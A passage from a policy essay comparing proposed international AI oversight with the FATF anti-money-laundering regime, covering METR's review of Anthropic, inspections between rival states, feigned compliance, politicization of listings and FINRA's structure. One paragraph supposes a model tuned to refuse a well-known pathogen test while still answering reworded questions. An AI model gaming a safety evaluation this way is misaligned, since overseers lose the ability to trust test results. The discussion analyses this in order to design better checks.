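Good methods also don't guarantee that states will keep using them. The United States and Russia had decades of experience inspecting each other's nuclear forces, yet Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that New START, the last treaty limiting those forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

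### METR's review of Anthropic

A recent review of Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn when a lab gives them access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free. It called the access unprecedented (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building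 AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's main index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

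Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. A regime that adjusted its training threshold each year would need those estimates of algorithmic progress.

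The review still told the public something Anthropic had not. In August the company had reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Only someone who had seen both versions of the August report could have noticed the difference in wording. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

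The review was voluntary, and Anthropic could limit it. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safer. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. An international assessor would need a legal right to enter and some control over what it published. FATF assessors often see less than METR did, but the country under review cannot remove most of their evidence from the published report.

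### Inspections that a rival could accept

Anthropic worried about what other developers might learn, and a government would also worry about what other governments might learn. Inspectors in a data center could learn how a model works, which military agencies use it and where the building is vulnerable to attack. China would have good reason to treat inspectors from the US Commerce Department as spies.

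In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Governments had lent the UN most of its inspectors. When the Security Council set up a replacement body later that year, it made the inspectors UN employees. FATF assessors are mostly officials on loan from member governments, so an AI body that copied FATF would start with the staffing arrangement that the UN had to give up in Iraq.

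Neutral staff would help. A state can reject an individual IAEA inspector, and inspectors answer to the agency, not to their home governments. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail in China, points out that the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese regulators. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because China, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian plants to offer for inspection. AI has no such neutral staff yet. The existing network of AI safety institutes is made up of government bodies, and China is not a member.

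Rivals could also build the equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such tests, but it did not take effect until 1990. Panda proposes an exchange between AI verification experts and recommends starting the technical work before a political opening appears. The network monitors that Harack and colleagues describe would be a sensible first project, because neither country would have to reveal how it makes its best chips.

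Limited disclosure would let inspectors learn whether a state had complied and very little else. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments that could measure plutonium from weapons inside a closed container and show only a green or red light. They built prototypes but never put the system into use.

Harack and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Two states would jointly build and guard a neutral data center. One would load the records of its training runs, the other would load its secret tests, and only the results would leave the center. Codes saved during training would prove that the records were genuine. Nobody has built such a center, and Harack and colleagues list the plan for building one as research still to be done.

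A smaller version is already possible with confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips that keeps data hidden while a program uses it. A developer and an evaluator can inspect a testing program together, then run it without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions. The UN board warns that this is probably not secure against every attack a government could try. Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. This is true of small computations, but Ansari reports that the most private kind of proof is still too inefficient for a large training run.

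The FATF's method could therefore support an AI regime that evaluated laws and regulators, and inspectors could add a rough count of chips in states that let them in. Limits on training would be harder to verify, particularly between rivals. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a December 2026 post by David (in Somerville), who is not an expert in the field, points out that states wanting such limits before the verification tools are ready would probably have to shut down their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. A shutdown is much easier to check than what a working data center is computing, but states would lose the medical research, office software and everything else that runs on the same chips.

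## Compliance for show

A state that complies for show passes the law, opens the office and sends delegates to the meetings, but does not intend to change what its officials or companies do. The fifth premise assumes that an AI regime could keep its standing even though some members would do this. The FATF has had to deal with such members for decades.

Honest governments can look much the same from abroad as those that comply for show. One may want to investigate money laundering but employ only three people who can follow a company's accounts. Another may supervise its banks properly but leave estate agents unsupervised, and admit it. A third may think that a rule requires less than the assessors say, and argue this openly. Open refusal isn't pretence either, as when the US Treasury publicly stopped collecting ownership reports from American companies.

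Assessors can't observe whether a government intends to comply or is only pretending, but they can look at what it does with help. If donors pay for investigators, a government that was only short of staff will usually put them to work, while one that was pretending will find reasons to keep them away from important cases. Even this test can mislead, because a government may deliberately underfund an agency and then claim it lacks the money.

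### When governments pretend

The political scientist Andrew Walter studied this kind of pretence after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when the G7 and the IMF pressed the region to adopt Western standards for banks and companies. *When Do Governments Implement Voluntary Codes and Standards?* (Walter 2004) identifies where compliance can fail. A parliament may reject the law. A government may pass it and then tell regulators not to enforce it strictly, for example by letting an insolvent bank stay open. Officials may lack the skills to enforce it or may take bribes, and companies may ignore it.

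Walter expected pretence where a standard is expensive to follow and hard for outsiders to check, which in the compliance model means a high C and a low q. Walter put the money laundering standards in this group. Stricter banking rules quickly impose costs on a few banks, while the benefit of a safer financial system comes later and is spread across everyone. Weak banks can therefore support a new law in public if they expect the government not to enforce it.

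To test the idea, Walter compared two standards. The IMF's standard for publishing economic data is easy to meet, and the IMF announces which countries meet it. International accounting rules are burdensome for companies with something to hide, and even experts struggle to judge how closely a country follows them. Of 18 countries that had recently been through major banking crises, 78 percent met the data standard and 6 percent had adopted the international or American accounting rules. This is good evidence that states avoid burdensome standards, but weaker evidence that they pretend to comply, since a country that hasn't adopted the accounting rules isn't pretending to follow them.

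Walter (2008), in *Governing finance*, found varying degrees of "mock" compliance in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand. The depth of the crisis and the family ownership of many firms made real compliance very expensive just when foreign pressure to comply was strongest. Richard Carney (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia*, also judged that companies and governments in the region generally feigned compliance with corporate governance rules. This differs from Drezner's sham standards, which involve disagreement among the great powers, because the great powers wanted the standards that the Asian governments were pretending to meet.

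Jason Sharman, one of the researchers who emailed the sellers of shell companies, thought money laundering laws reached the developing world for a similar reason. WealthBriefing's review of his book *The Money Laundry* quotes the argument that these laws spread as "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have," not because they stopped criminals from using banks. Nauru passed a new money laundering law in 2008, when it had no working bank. The island had once sold licenses to hundreds of shell banks, so the law was not absurd, but it had very little left to regulate.

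Rich countries can also lose sight of what the laws are for. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) reports asking policymakers and prosecutors around the European Union what their policy was meant to achieve. Some said its purpose was to comply with the FATF's 40 Recommendations.

### The gap between law and practice

In a report on its fourth round of evaluations, the FATF (2022) compared the technical compliance ratings of the 120 jurisdictions assessed by the end of 2021 with their effectiveness ratings.

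| Share rated satisfactory | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 jurisdictions | 76% | 21% |
| All 120, company ownership only | 52% | 9% |

The first three rows are averages across all of a country's ratings. "Satisfactory" means compliant or largely compliant for the laws, and high or substantial for effectiveness. The overall figure for laws was 36 percent in 2012, and FATF credits its evaluations with the improvement. But it criticizes many countries for taking a "tick box" approach to legislation instead of focusing on results. Only 10 percent of countries had effective supervision, and 3 percent had banks and other businesses that were effective at preventing laundering.

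The comparison makes the gap look bigger than it was. When a country passed a new law after its evaluation, the FATF raised its technical rating in the follow-up but left its effectiveness rating unchanged. The effect can be calculated for one subject, how well countries assess their own risks. At the time of the visits, 51 percent had satisfactory rules on this and about 34 percent were effective, a gap of 17 points. Follow-up raised the first figure to 75 percent and left the second alone, so the gap grew to 41 points, more than half of which came from updating only one of the two ratings.

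A gap remains after that correction, and some of it looks like preparation for the assessors. In a sample of 59 evaluations, nearly two-thirds of countries had finished a risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, and about a third of those had done so in the last six months. For more than half of the countries assessed, it was their first. This doesn't prove bad faith, since an evaluation is a natural deadline, but a government that finishes its risk assessment three months before the visit can't have done much about the risks by the time assessors arrive.

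Technical compliance, the legal side, has kept improving. It is above 75 percent in every major area of the FATF's work, according to NGM's summary of the FATF's 2024–25 annual report. Effectiveness ratings will take longer to update, because countries get new ones only when their turn comes in the current round. In an earlier annual report, the FATF (2024) had warned that technical compliance is not enough to protect economies and societies.

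### Whether the laws reduce crime

By the FATF's definition, an effective system should leave criminals with less money. Estimates of whether it does are discouraging, but very rough. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the policy researcher Ronald Pol, who calculated that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 percent. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, at least a hundred times what the authorities recover.

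Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, admits that the data are poor and that the findings can't be definitive. Nobody has measured criminal income properly, so the $3 trillion figure could be far off. The cost of compliance is also uncertain. LexisNexis, which sells compliance products and so has an interest in a high number, put annual costs at $25.3 billion in the United States, $83.5 billion in Europe and $1.5 billion in six Asian markets, or about $110 billion in total.

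A bigger objection is that the laws might do more than recover money. If fear of getting caught puts someone off a fraud, there is nothing to recover. The laws may also help police convict the heads of criminal groups. But a drug dealer who finds laundering too difficult may just spend the cash, which reduces laundering without reducing drug dealing. Even if Pol's number is roughly right, it shows that confiscation is rare, not how much crime there would be without the laws.

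Oliver Bullough's book *Everybody Loves Our Dollars* argues that decades of effort have not meaningfully reduced money laundering. El Khoury (2026) recounts in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* that the scale is still broadly in line with old estimates of 2 to 5 percent of world GDP, and that a lack of laws isn't the reason. But a range that wide could hide a large success or a large failure, since a fall from 4 percent of world GDP to 3 would leave the estimate unchanged. Judge and Kashyap (2024) are more careful in *Anti-Money Laundering*, calling the system expensive and apparently far from effective while granting that its efficacy is hard to measure.

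The most damaging criticism concerns the evaluations themselves. For *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), Halliday, Levi and Reuter closely examined four of the IMF's assessments, with the Fund's cooperation, and visited three of the countries. They found that assessors in the round that ended in 2012 had looked almost entirely at formal compliance. Very corrupt countries with huge flows of illicit money had received ratings on the core rules similar to those of much cleaner ones. A bank has little reason to rely on ratings that don't distinguish between such countries. They also found no attempt by the FATF to show that following its standards would bring a country closer to the FATF's goals, a claim it had relied on being plausible.

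### What rating effectiveness changed

In 2013 the FATF addressed compliance for show by adopting an assessment method that rates effectiveness. Assessors now ask how many suspicious transactions banks have reported, what investigators did with the reports, who went to prison and how much money the state confiscated.

*Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (Pol, 2018) argues that most of what the FATF calls outcomes are outputs, such as investigations and reports. A prosecutor could double the number of money laundering convictions by adding the charge to every case in which a small dealer deposited drug money in a bank. This would improve the figures without affecting the professionals who launder money for large gangs.

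By 2020, the critics who had hoped for the most from the new method were disappointed. In *Why Do Transnational Legal Orders Persist?*, Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2020) saw little serious measurement of effectiveness in the new evaluations. They had earlier read the IMF's older reports closely and found that assessors let governments choose many of the business representatives the assessors met, and had no systematic way of using press investigations. No evaluation had sent investigators to pose as suspicious customers, as the researchers in *Global Shell Games* did.

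Panama is a good test of the remedy, because it left the grey list and then returned. It first left in February 2016, after passing a broad money laundering law and restricting anonymous shares. Weeks later, newspapers published the Panama Papers, leaked files from a Panamanian law firm that had set up more than 200,000 offshore companies. Most of the files were older than the reforms, so they are poor evidence of how the new law was working. An evaluation under the 2013 method was better evidence, and in June 2019 the FATF put Panama back on the list. Its new plan was largely about practice. Panama had to make sure that firms checked who really owned the companies they served, supervise businesses outside finance and show that it could prosecute people who laundered the proceeds of foreign tax crimes. Panama did not leave the list again until October 2023.

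Panama's return was not unusual. Of the 18 jurisdictions on the list in October 2026, 11 had been on it before and left between 2013 and 2018: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Vietnam. Their earlier plans mostly required laws and new institutions. They returned to the list after evaluations that also covered what those laws and institutions had done. Probably some of these governments were pretending to comply the first time and others lacked the staff. The FATF's standards had also become stricter in between, so a country could return without having got worse.

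The remedy lets the FATF detect a law that nobody uses, though this may take several years. It has also made compliance harder to fake. A parliament can pass a law in a week, but a record of prosecutions requires police, prosecutors and judges to spend time on cases, and some of those cases will be real. It remains unclear whether the prosecutions reduce crime, and a government that knows what assessors count can still produce more of it. It's too early to say whether countries that left the list under the newer, more practical plans will do better, because very few have been evaluated again.

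### Staged compliance on AI

By Walter's reasoning, the risk of pretence would vary a lot between AI rules. Most states would comply with a duty to publish safety frameworks, because it is easy to meet and anyone can check whether a developer has done so. A ban on releasing the parameters of dangerous models would be a heavy burden for some developers, but a release is public, so a state would have to either obey or refuse openly. Limits on training runs or automated research are both burdensome and hard to observe. These are the rules states would be most tempted to follow for show, and they also matter most if frontier AI is as dangerous as the heads of the labs have suggested.

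The easiest way for a government to fake compliance is to set up a safety institute with no right of access to models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their new models before release. By the following spring, most had reportedly not given Britain's institute that access, and the institute had no legal power to require it. Britain acted in good faith, and its institute has since tested many models with developers' consent. But a government that only wanted to look compliant could set up an institute with the same legal form and hire a dozen people. FATF-style assessors would catch this quite easily by asking which models the institute had tested before release, what it had asked for and not received, and whether any developer had changed anything as a result.

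Assessors could also detect an unused licensing law by asking for records of applications, refusals, inspections and fines. If there were none, they would need to check how much computing power the country has, since a country with no large data centers may have no one to license. They would also have to allow for a slow start. South Korea's AI law, which is not a licensing law, took effect in January 2026 with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. Announcing a delay is honest, but if the government kept extending it because a favored company wasn't ready, it would be going easy on that company in the way Walter described.

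Models tuned to pass a test are harder to catch. In April 2025, Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking where people vote on chatbots' answers, and it came second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. No regulator was involved, but a developer could do something similar with a safety test. It could train a model to refuse the questions in a well-known test on pathogens while the model still answered them when reworded. The state would then truthfully report that its institute had tested every new model and that all had passed.

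The FATF's remedy would make this worse if assessors gave credit for the number of tests passed. They should ask instead whether the institute writes fresh questions, keeps them secret and retests the model that customers use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software recognized the test and cut emissions while it lasted. American researchers found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road.

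The remedy would almost entirely miss secret work done alongside declared work. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. It then expanded a secret weapons program, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1992. In an AI regime, a state could open its commercial labs to all inspectors, fine a lab for reporting an incident late, and train a military model elsewhere. FATF-style assessors would probably rate that state as effective, because everything they examined would be working. Only technical monitoring or an informer could expose the secret site, and the good rating would then badly damage the regime's reputation.

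### Show as a first step

One reply is that compliance that starts as pretence becomes real over time. A law passed to please foreigners still creates an agency, whose staff want budgets, cases and promotions. Banks hire compliance officers, who want rival banks to face the same rules. A later government may inherit powers it would never have won from parliament itself.

There is some evidence for this. Sharman thought that most developing states had adopted their anti-money-laundering laws largely for appearances. But he and Chaikin pointed out in *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems* (2009) that these recent laws give the authorities far more financial information, which they can use against corrupt officials.

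Indonesia fits the argument well. The FATF blacklisted it in 2001, and in 2002 it passed a money laundering law that created a financial intelligence unit. Several years later, the unit noticed about 25 billion rupiah, then worth close to $3 million, passing through the accounts of a junior tax official, Gayus Tambunan. The case became a national scandal, and a court convicted Tambunan in 2011. Indonesia became a full member of the FATF in 2023. But one success doesn't show how often this happens, and Indonesia had a strong anti-corruption movement and a free press, which many listed countries lack.

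The new officials and firms may also have motives other than reducing crime. *Why Do Transnational Legal Orders Persist?* describes industries that advise banks and governments on compliance. The director of one large bank's compliance division guessed that it spent about $2 billion a year on this work. People who earn a living from the rules have a strong interest in keeping them, whether or not the rules reduce laundering. The same chapter warns that the rules also give authoritarian leaders new tools for monitoring and suppressing opponents, for instance by charging them with money laundering. Similarly, a government that wanted to control what chatbots tell voters could start enforcing an AI licensing law that had been passed for show.

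The FATF's figures give the reply only limited support. Its members, most of which have had these laws for longer, do better on effectiveness, at 43 percent against 14 percent for other countries. But they are also much richer, and wealth alone might explain the difference. Even the members fell short on more than half of their ratings after three decades of evaluations.

The reply is weaker for AI because it depends on having time to wait. Indonesia's unit took most of a decade to go from a law on paper to a well-known case, while bank accounts changed very little. An AI institute founded for show in 2027 and doing serious work by 2035 would have missed many generations of models. A regime's designers could shorten the wait by insisting that the first law include a right of access to models and data centers, even if the government had no plans to use it. A new minister or an ambitious director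 could then use that power at once, without going back to a parliament that the labs would by then have learned to lobby.

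## Politicization and capture

Politicization or capture of the reviewing body could harm an AI regime more than states complying only for show, because a government that can point to biased reviewers has a respectable reason to ignore them.

Politicization occurs when members make particular decisions to serve their foreign policy, while capture concerns who controls the body over time. A body that is usually fair can make a political decision in a crisis. A captured body can apply its criteria consistently in every case and still favor whoever captured it, because they wrote the criteria to suit themselves.

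Politicization and capture require different evidence. To prove politicization, a critic would need to show that two countries with similar ratings and progress were treated differently, with some sign that the difference followed the interests of powerful members. Records of delegates' private arguments would be even better evidence. To prove capture, a critic would need to show years of decisions that kept favoring the same companies or the same state over the body's stated purpose. One bad rule isn't enough, and neither is industry funding.

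### Pakistan's four years on the grey list

The criteria in FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* allow a member to nominate a country for review over a specific risk, whatever the country's ratings. In February 2018 the United States and Britain nominated Pakistan, with French and German support. China and Saudi Arabia initially objected but then dropped their objections, and the FATF put Pakistan on the grey list that June, four months before assessors arrived for its full evaluation.

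In *The geopolitics of Pakistan's 2018 greylisting by the Financial Action Task Force*, Shah (2021) accepts that there were valid reasons for the listing but argues that geopolitics was crucial. The Trump administration wanted Pakistan's help in ending the war in Afghanistan, and India wanted to stop attacks from across the border. In Shah's account, the FATF disregarded its own procedures to list Pakistan quickly.

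There were also valid reasons to list Pakistan. Foreign Policy's *Financial Crimes and Punishment* (2018) describes the country's minister of religious affairs sharing a stage in September 2018 with Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, whom the UN had sanctioned for his part in the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In the evaluation published in October 2019, Pakistan fell short on 30 of the 40 Recommendations and rated low on 10 of the 11 outcomes. Either result would have sent it to review without a nomination. Politics therefore probably brought the listing forward by about two years, but the listing would likely have happened anyway.

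The most quoted evidence of politicization is a remark by India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, in July 2021. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan likely to approach FATF president against India* quotes him as saying, "Due to us, Pakistan is under the lens of FATF." Firstpost's *Centre's efforts ensured Pakistan remained in FATF's grey list* reports that he was speaking at a training program for leaders of his own party. The remark is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because he had good reason to exaggerate his government's influence to that audience. Pakistan's complaint about procedure is stronger, because India co-chaired the group that reviewed Pakistan's progress despite its own dispute with Pakistan.

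The FATF's president at the time, Marcus Pleyer, denied that India was responsible. According to The Tribune, he told reporters that the FATF is a technical body in which 39 jurisdictions decide by consensus. But consensus can also work against a listed country, because members have to agree to remove it. *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Türkiye was apparently the only member that backed Pakistan's removal in one earlier round. A single hostile member could in principle hold up an exit for years. The FATF took Pakistan off the list in October 2022, after Pakistan had completed all 34 items in its two action plans (FATF 2022), so India either lacked that power or chose not to use it.

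India has since tried to put Pakistan back on the FATF grey list. *Pakistan's answer to India's FATF play*, published in The News, cites a May 2025 Reuters report on the plan. According to Aaj English TV, Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Asif, later announced that the review group had decided against a relisting, and he credited support from China, Türkiye and Japan. An Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, became the FATF's vice-president in July 2026, but Pakistan was still off the list after the October plenary. FATF officers have no power to add a country to the list, according to a RUSI expert in *No vice president can add a country to the FATF Grey List* (2026).

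Ministers in both countries have told voters that a country's friends and enemies decide whether the FATF lists it. Many of the people who apply the rules now agree. *The sustainability of the international AML regime* (2023), based on interviews in Pakistan's financial sector, found that compliance officers considered the FATF's treatment of their country lopsided and politically motivated. Interviews can't show whether they were right, but a compliance officer who believes this has less reason to take the rules seriously.

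### Russia and the limits of American influence

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on February 24, 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had never suspended a member before, according to Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia's task force membership* (2023). FATF (2023) condemned the invasion and said it suspended Russia because the country's actions ran counter to the body's core principles. It did not claim that Russia's money laundering controls had failed, and its 2019 evaluation of them had been fairly good. Russia still has to follow the standards and pay its dues.

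This was openly a foreign-policy decision. It concerned membership, though, and a suspension does not tell banks to treat Russian customers as riskier.

Ukraine had been asking FATF to blacklist Russia since April 2022. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (2024) reports that members failed to agree on a listing in October 2024, the same week Russia hosted BRICS leaders in Kazan. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had opposed it, according to Reuters sources cited in UNN's *FATF refuses to blacklist Russia at Ukraine's request*. Members could agree only on a call for vigilance, in which FATF (2024) mentioned Russia's growing financial ties with countries under countermeasures, along with ransomware and the financing of weapons programs.

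If Washington controlled the FATF's lists, Russia would almost certainly have been on one by then. That counts against the simplest version of the charge, that the FATF is an American weapon. But Ukraine also complains of politicization. *FATF Upholds Russia's Membership Suspension; Fails to Blacklist*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Finance, calls the evidence of Russian violations overwhelming. Members could have listed Russia over specific risks, as they did Pakistan after its supporters gave way in 2018, but Russia's supporters held out. Because the FATF decides by consensus, a country with determined supporters can avoid being listed whether or not it complies.

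### Iran's exemption for armed groups

Iran is the case where American hostility is hardest to separate from the published criteria, because both point to the same result. The FATF objected that Iran's law on terrorist financing exempted groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism," according to the statement that Albania's Financial Intelligence Agency reproduces. It also objected that Iran had not ratified two UN conventions, on organized crime and on terrorist financing. A country with such an exemption fails the Recommendations on their plain meaning, regardless of who opposes it.

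The timing helps to separate the two explanations. In June 2016, a few months after the nuclear deal took effect, the FATF suspended its countermeasures in return for Iran's action plan. President Trump left the deal in May 2018 and began what he called a maximum pressure campaign. The FATF kept extending Iran's deadlines, restored some measures in 2019 and restored the rest only in February 2020, 21 months after the American withdrawal. If it had been following American policy, it would have restored them all immediately after the withdrawal.

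Politics can still enter through the criteria. The United States designates Hamas and Hezbollah as terrorist groups, but the UN Security Council does not, so two governments can both outlaw terrorist financing but disagree about who is a terrorist. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025), a Washington think tank, called for the United States to create its own designation for countries such as South Africa that do not list the two groups, so that their laws would match American "national security and foreign policy objectives." The FATF had taken South Africa off the grey list a week earlier. It counts slightly in the FATF's favor that anyone who wanted to punish South Africa for its foreign policy had to act outside the FATF.

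### The quick exit of the United Arab Emirates

FATF put the United Arab Emirates on its grey list in 2022 and removed it in February 2024. Reuters' *UAE dropped from FATF's financial crime watch list in win for nation* (2024) described the removal as a win that could improve the country's standing abroad. African countries on the list have taken longer on average to get off it.

Transparency International's *Unfinished business* called the decision controversial. It said the Emirates had taken some steps in the right direction but questioned whether they were enough, given Dubai's long record of selling property to corrupt foreign officials. L'Orient Today's *The UAE is trying to improve its financial reputation* said the decision seemed political. In April the European Parliament objected to the Commission's plan to take the country off the EU's own list (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2024, *European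 Parliament heeds TI EU calls to rebuff Commission proposal*). The Commission removed the country anyway in 2025.

The Emirates are an important American partner and have a lot of money to invest in Europe, so it is reasonable to suspect that favors helped them get off the FATF's list quickly. But they were also an important partner in 2022, when the FATF listed them. A rich government can hire hundreds of investigators in a year, which Haiti cannot, and that would explain a quick exit without any favors. The next full evaluation will be a better test. If assessors find that prosecutions dropped soon after the delisting, the critics will have a good case.

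### Whether friends of Washington get better treatment

Four cases are too few to show whether alliances matter in general. No statistical study seems to have tested whether ties to the United States or other powerful members predict listing among countries with similar ratings.

The closest study looks at other kinds of bias. In *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, Littrell (2021) ranked 106 countries on their FATF ratings and found that some scored far better on effectiveness than on their laws, while others scored far worse.

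| | Rank on laws | Rank on effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| Canada | 83 | 24 |
| Australia | 81 | 13 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
| Iceland | 10 | 78 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |
| Vanuatu | 9 | 102 |

Littrell then compared 61 countries with white or black majorities, holding constant the size of the economy, income per person, the rank on laws and a few other factors. Countries with black majorities ranked 22 places lower on effectiveness than otherwise similar countries, and small islands ranked 20 places lower. Ranks on laws did not differ clearly by race. This pattern would fit biased assessors, because rating effectiveness takes more judgment than checking whether a law exists.

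It would also fit real differences that Littrell didn't measure, such as how well the courts work. The sample is small for so many variables, and Littrell concedes that critics could accuse the paper of torturing its data. Littrell also worked at the central bank of the Bahamas, a country that had recently spent two years on the grey list. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) found that wealth and size explain most of the variation in compliance, probably because a working system has high fixed costs. A small island has to pay for a financial intelligence unit out of a much smaller budget than a large country does.

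Being allied with Washington does little to explain Littrell's ranks. Iceland, a NATO member, ranked close to the Cayman Islands. It was also on the grey list from 2019 to 2020, despite being a FATF member. That listing weakens a common criticism, which Tom Keatinge of RUSI made when the FATF listed Malta in 2021. According to BusinessNow.mt, he thought that members had yet to "name-and-shame" one of their own and had little reason to, since their turn would come. Besides Iceland, members went on to list Türkiye that October and South Africa in 2023, but they have never listed a G7 country.

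VIXIO's *FATF's Greylisting, Benchmarked* (2023), a commercial analysis, added up each country's 51 ratings and found that the totals often did not match the FATF's listing decisions. This is weak evidence of politicization because the FATF doesn't list countries by their totals. It skips some small financial sectors and gives countries time to improve before it decides. A fair test would look only at countries that crossed the referral thresholds and ask whether American allies among them had longer to improve or left the list after completing less of their plan.

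On this evidence, the published criteria decide most cases, while politics affects the timing of decisions and the outcomes for countries with very strong allies or enemies. Action plans help because a government's enemies eventually run out of unfinished items to cite, and Pakistan's exit is the best example of this.

### When governments misuse the rules

A government can also use neutral standards against its opponents at home. Recommendation 8 asks countries to protect non-profits from terrorists who might use them to raise or move money. A government that dislikes a human rights group can cite the recommendation when it freezes the group's accounts.

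Amnesty International closed its Indian office in 2020 after the authorities froze its accounts. Aakar Patel, the chair of its Indian board, later accused the government of having "leveraged" the FATF's recommendations to tighten laws that it used to silence critics, as quoted in *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025). In December 2020, after a critical FATF evaluation, Türkiye passed a law on the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Most of its 43 articles dealt with other subjects, and some let the interior minister suspend a charity's officers during a terrorism investigation.

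Neither government followed the FATF's wishes very closely. Since 2016, the FATF had told countries to restrict only non-profits that face a real risk, and in 2024 it marked India down on Recommendation 8. But until recently it had no good way to deal with a country that went too far, because its procedures covered missing controls but not excessive ones.

In June 2025 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) amended its rules. The U.S. Treasury, which was closely involved in developing the change, said in *Treasury Endorses New International Payments Standards* that the FATF can now better assess and address cases in which a country disrupts charities under the guise of fighting terrorist financing. Less than a year later, an article in Just Security, an online law journal, accused the US government of misusing the same kind of rules against American non-profits and called the FATF's evaluation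 an opportunity to hold the government to account.

AI safety rules would be easier to abuse because they deal directly with what people may say and ask. A 2024 Chinese technical standard on generative AI safety has developers test their models with questions the models should refuse, and requires a refusal rate of at least 95 percent. The first risks it lists are violations of "core socialist values," such as inciting people to overthrow the political system. A model could pass by refusing to discuss the Tiananmen killings. An international body that gave credit for mandatory safety tests without checking the questions would be giving credit for censorship.

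Democratic governments have also been tempted to politicize AI oversight. In March 2024, days after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, India told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models. India dropped the requirement two weeks later. In July 2025, the United States ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what it called ideological bias. Surveillance is another risk, since a government could use a register of who rents large amounts of computing power to identify the journalists and opposition groups on it.

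An AI body could limit the abuse by defining its subject narrowly, as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over models, and giving countries no credit for anything else. It could also adopt from the start the FATF's 2025 idea of marking countries down for using safety as a pretext. China would presumably object to such a rule, and the United States might too.

### How Wall Street's regulator works

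The AI companies' favorite model for a standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which raises the question of capture because the firms it regulates also fund it. FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join. More than 3,000 firms pay it fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

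The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees FINRA by approving its rules, inspecting its work and hearing appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal court. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the case. FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns of "composition drift," in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board moves away from public priorities. For example, a retired professor serving as a public governor might take a seat on a bank's advisory council.

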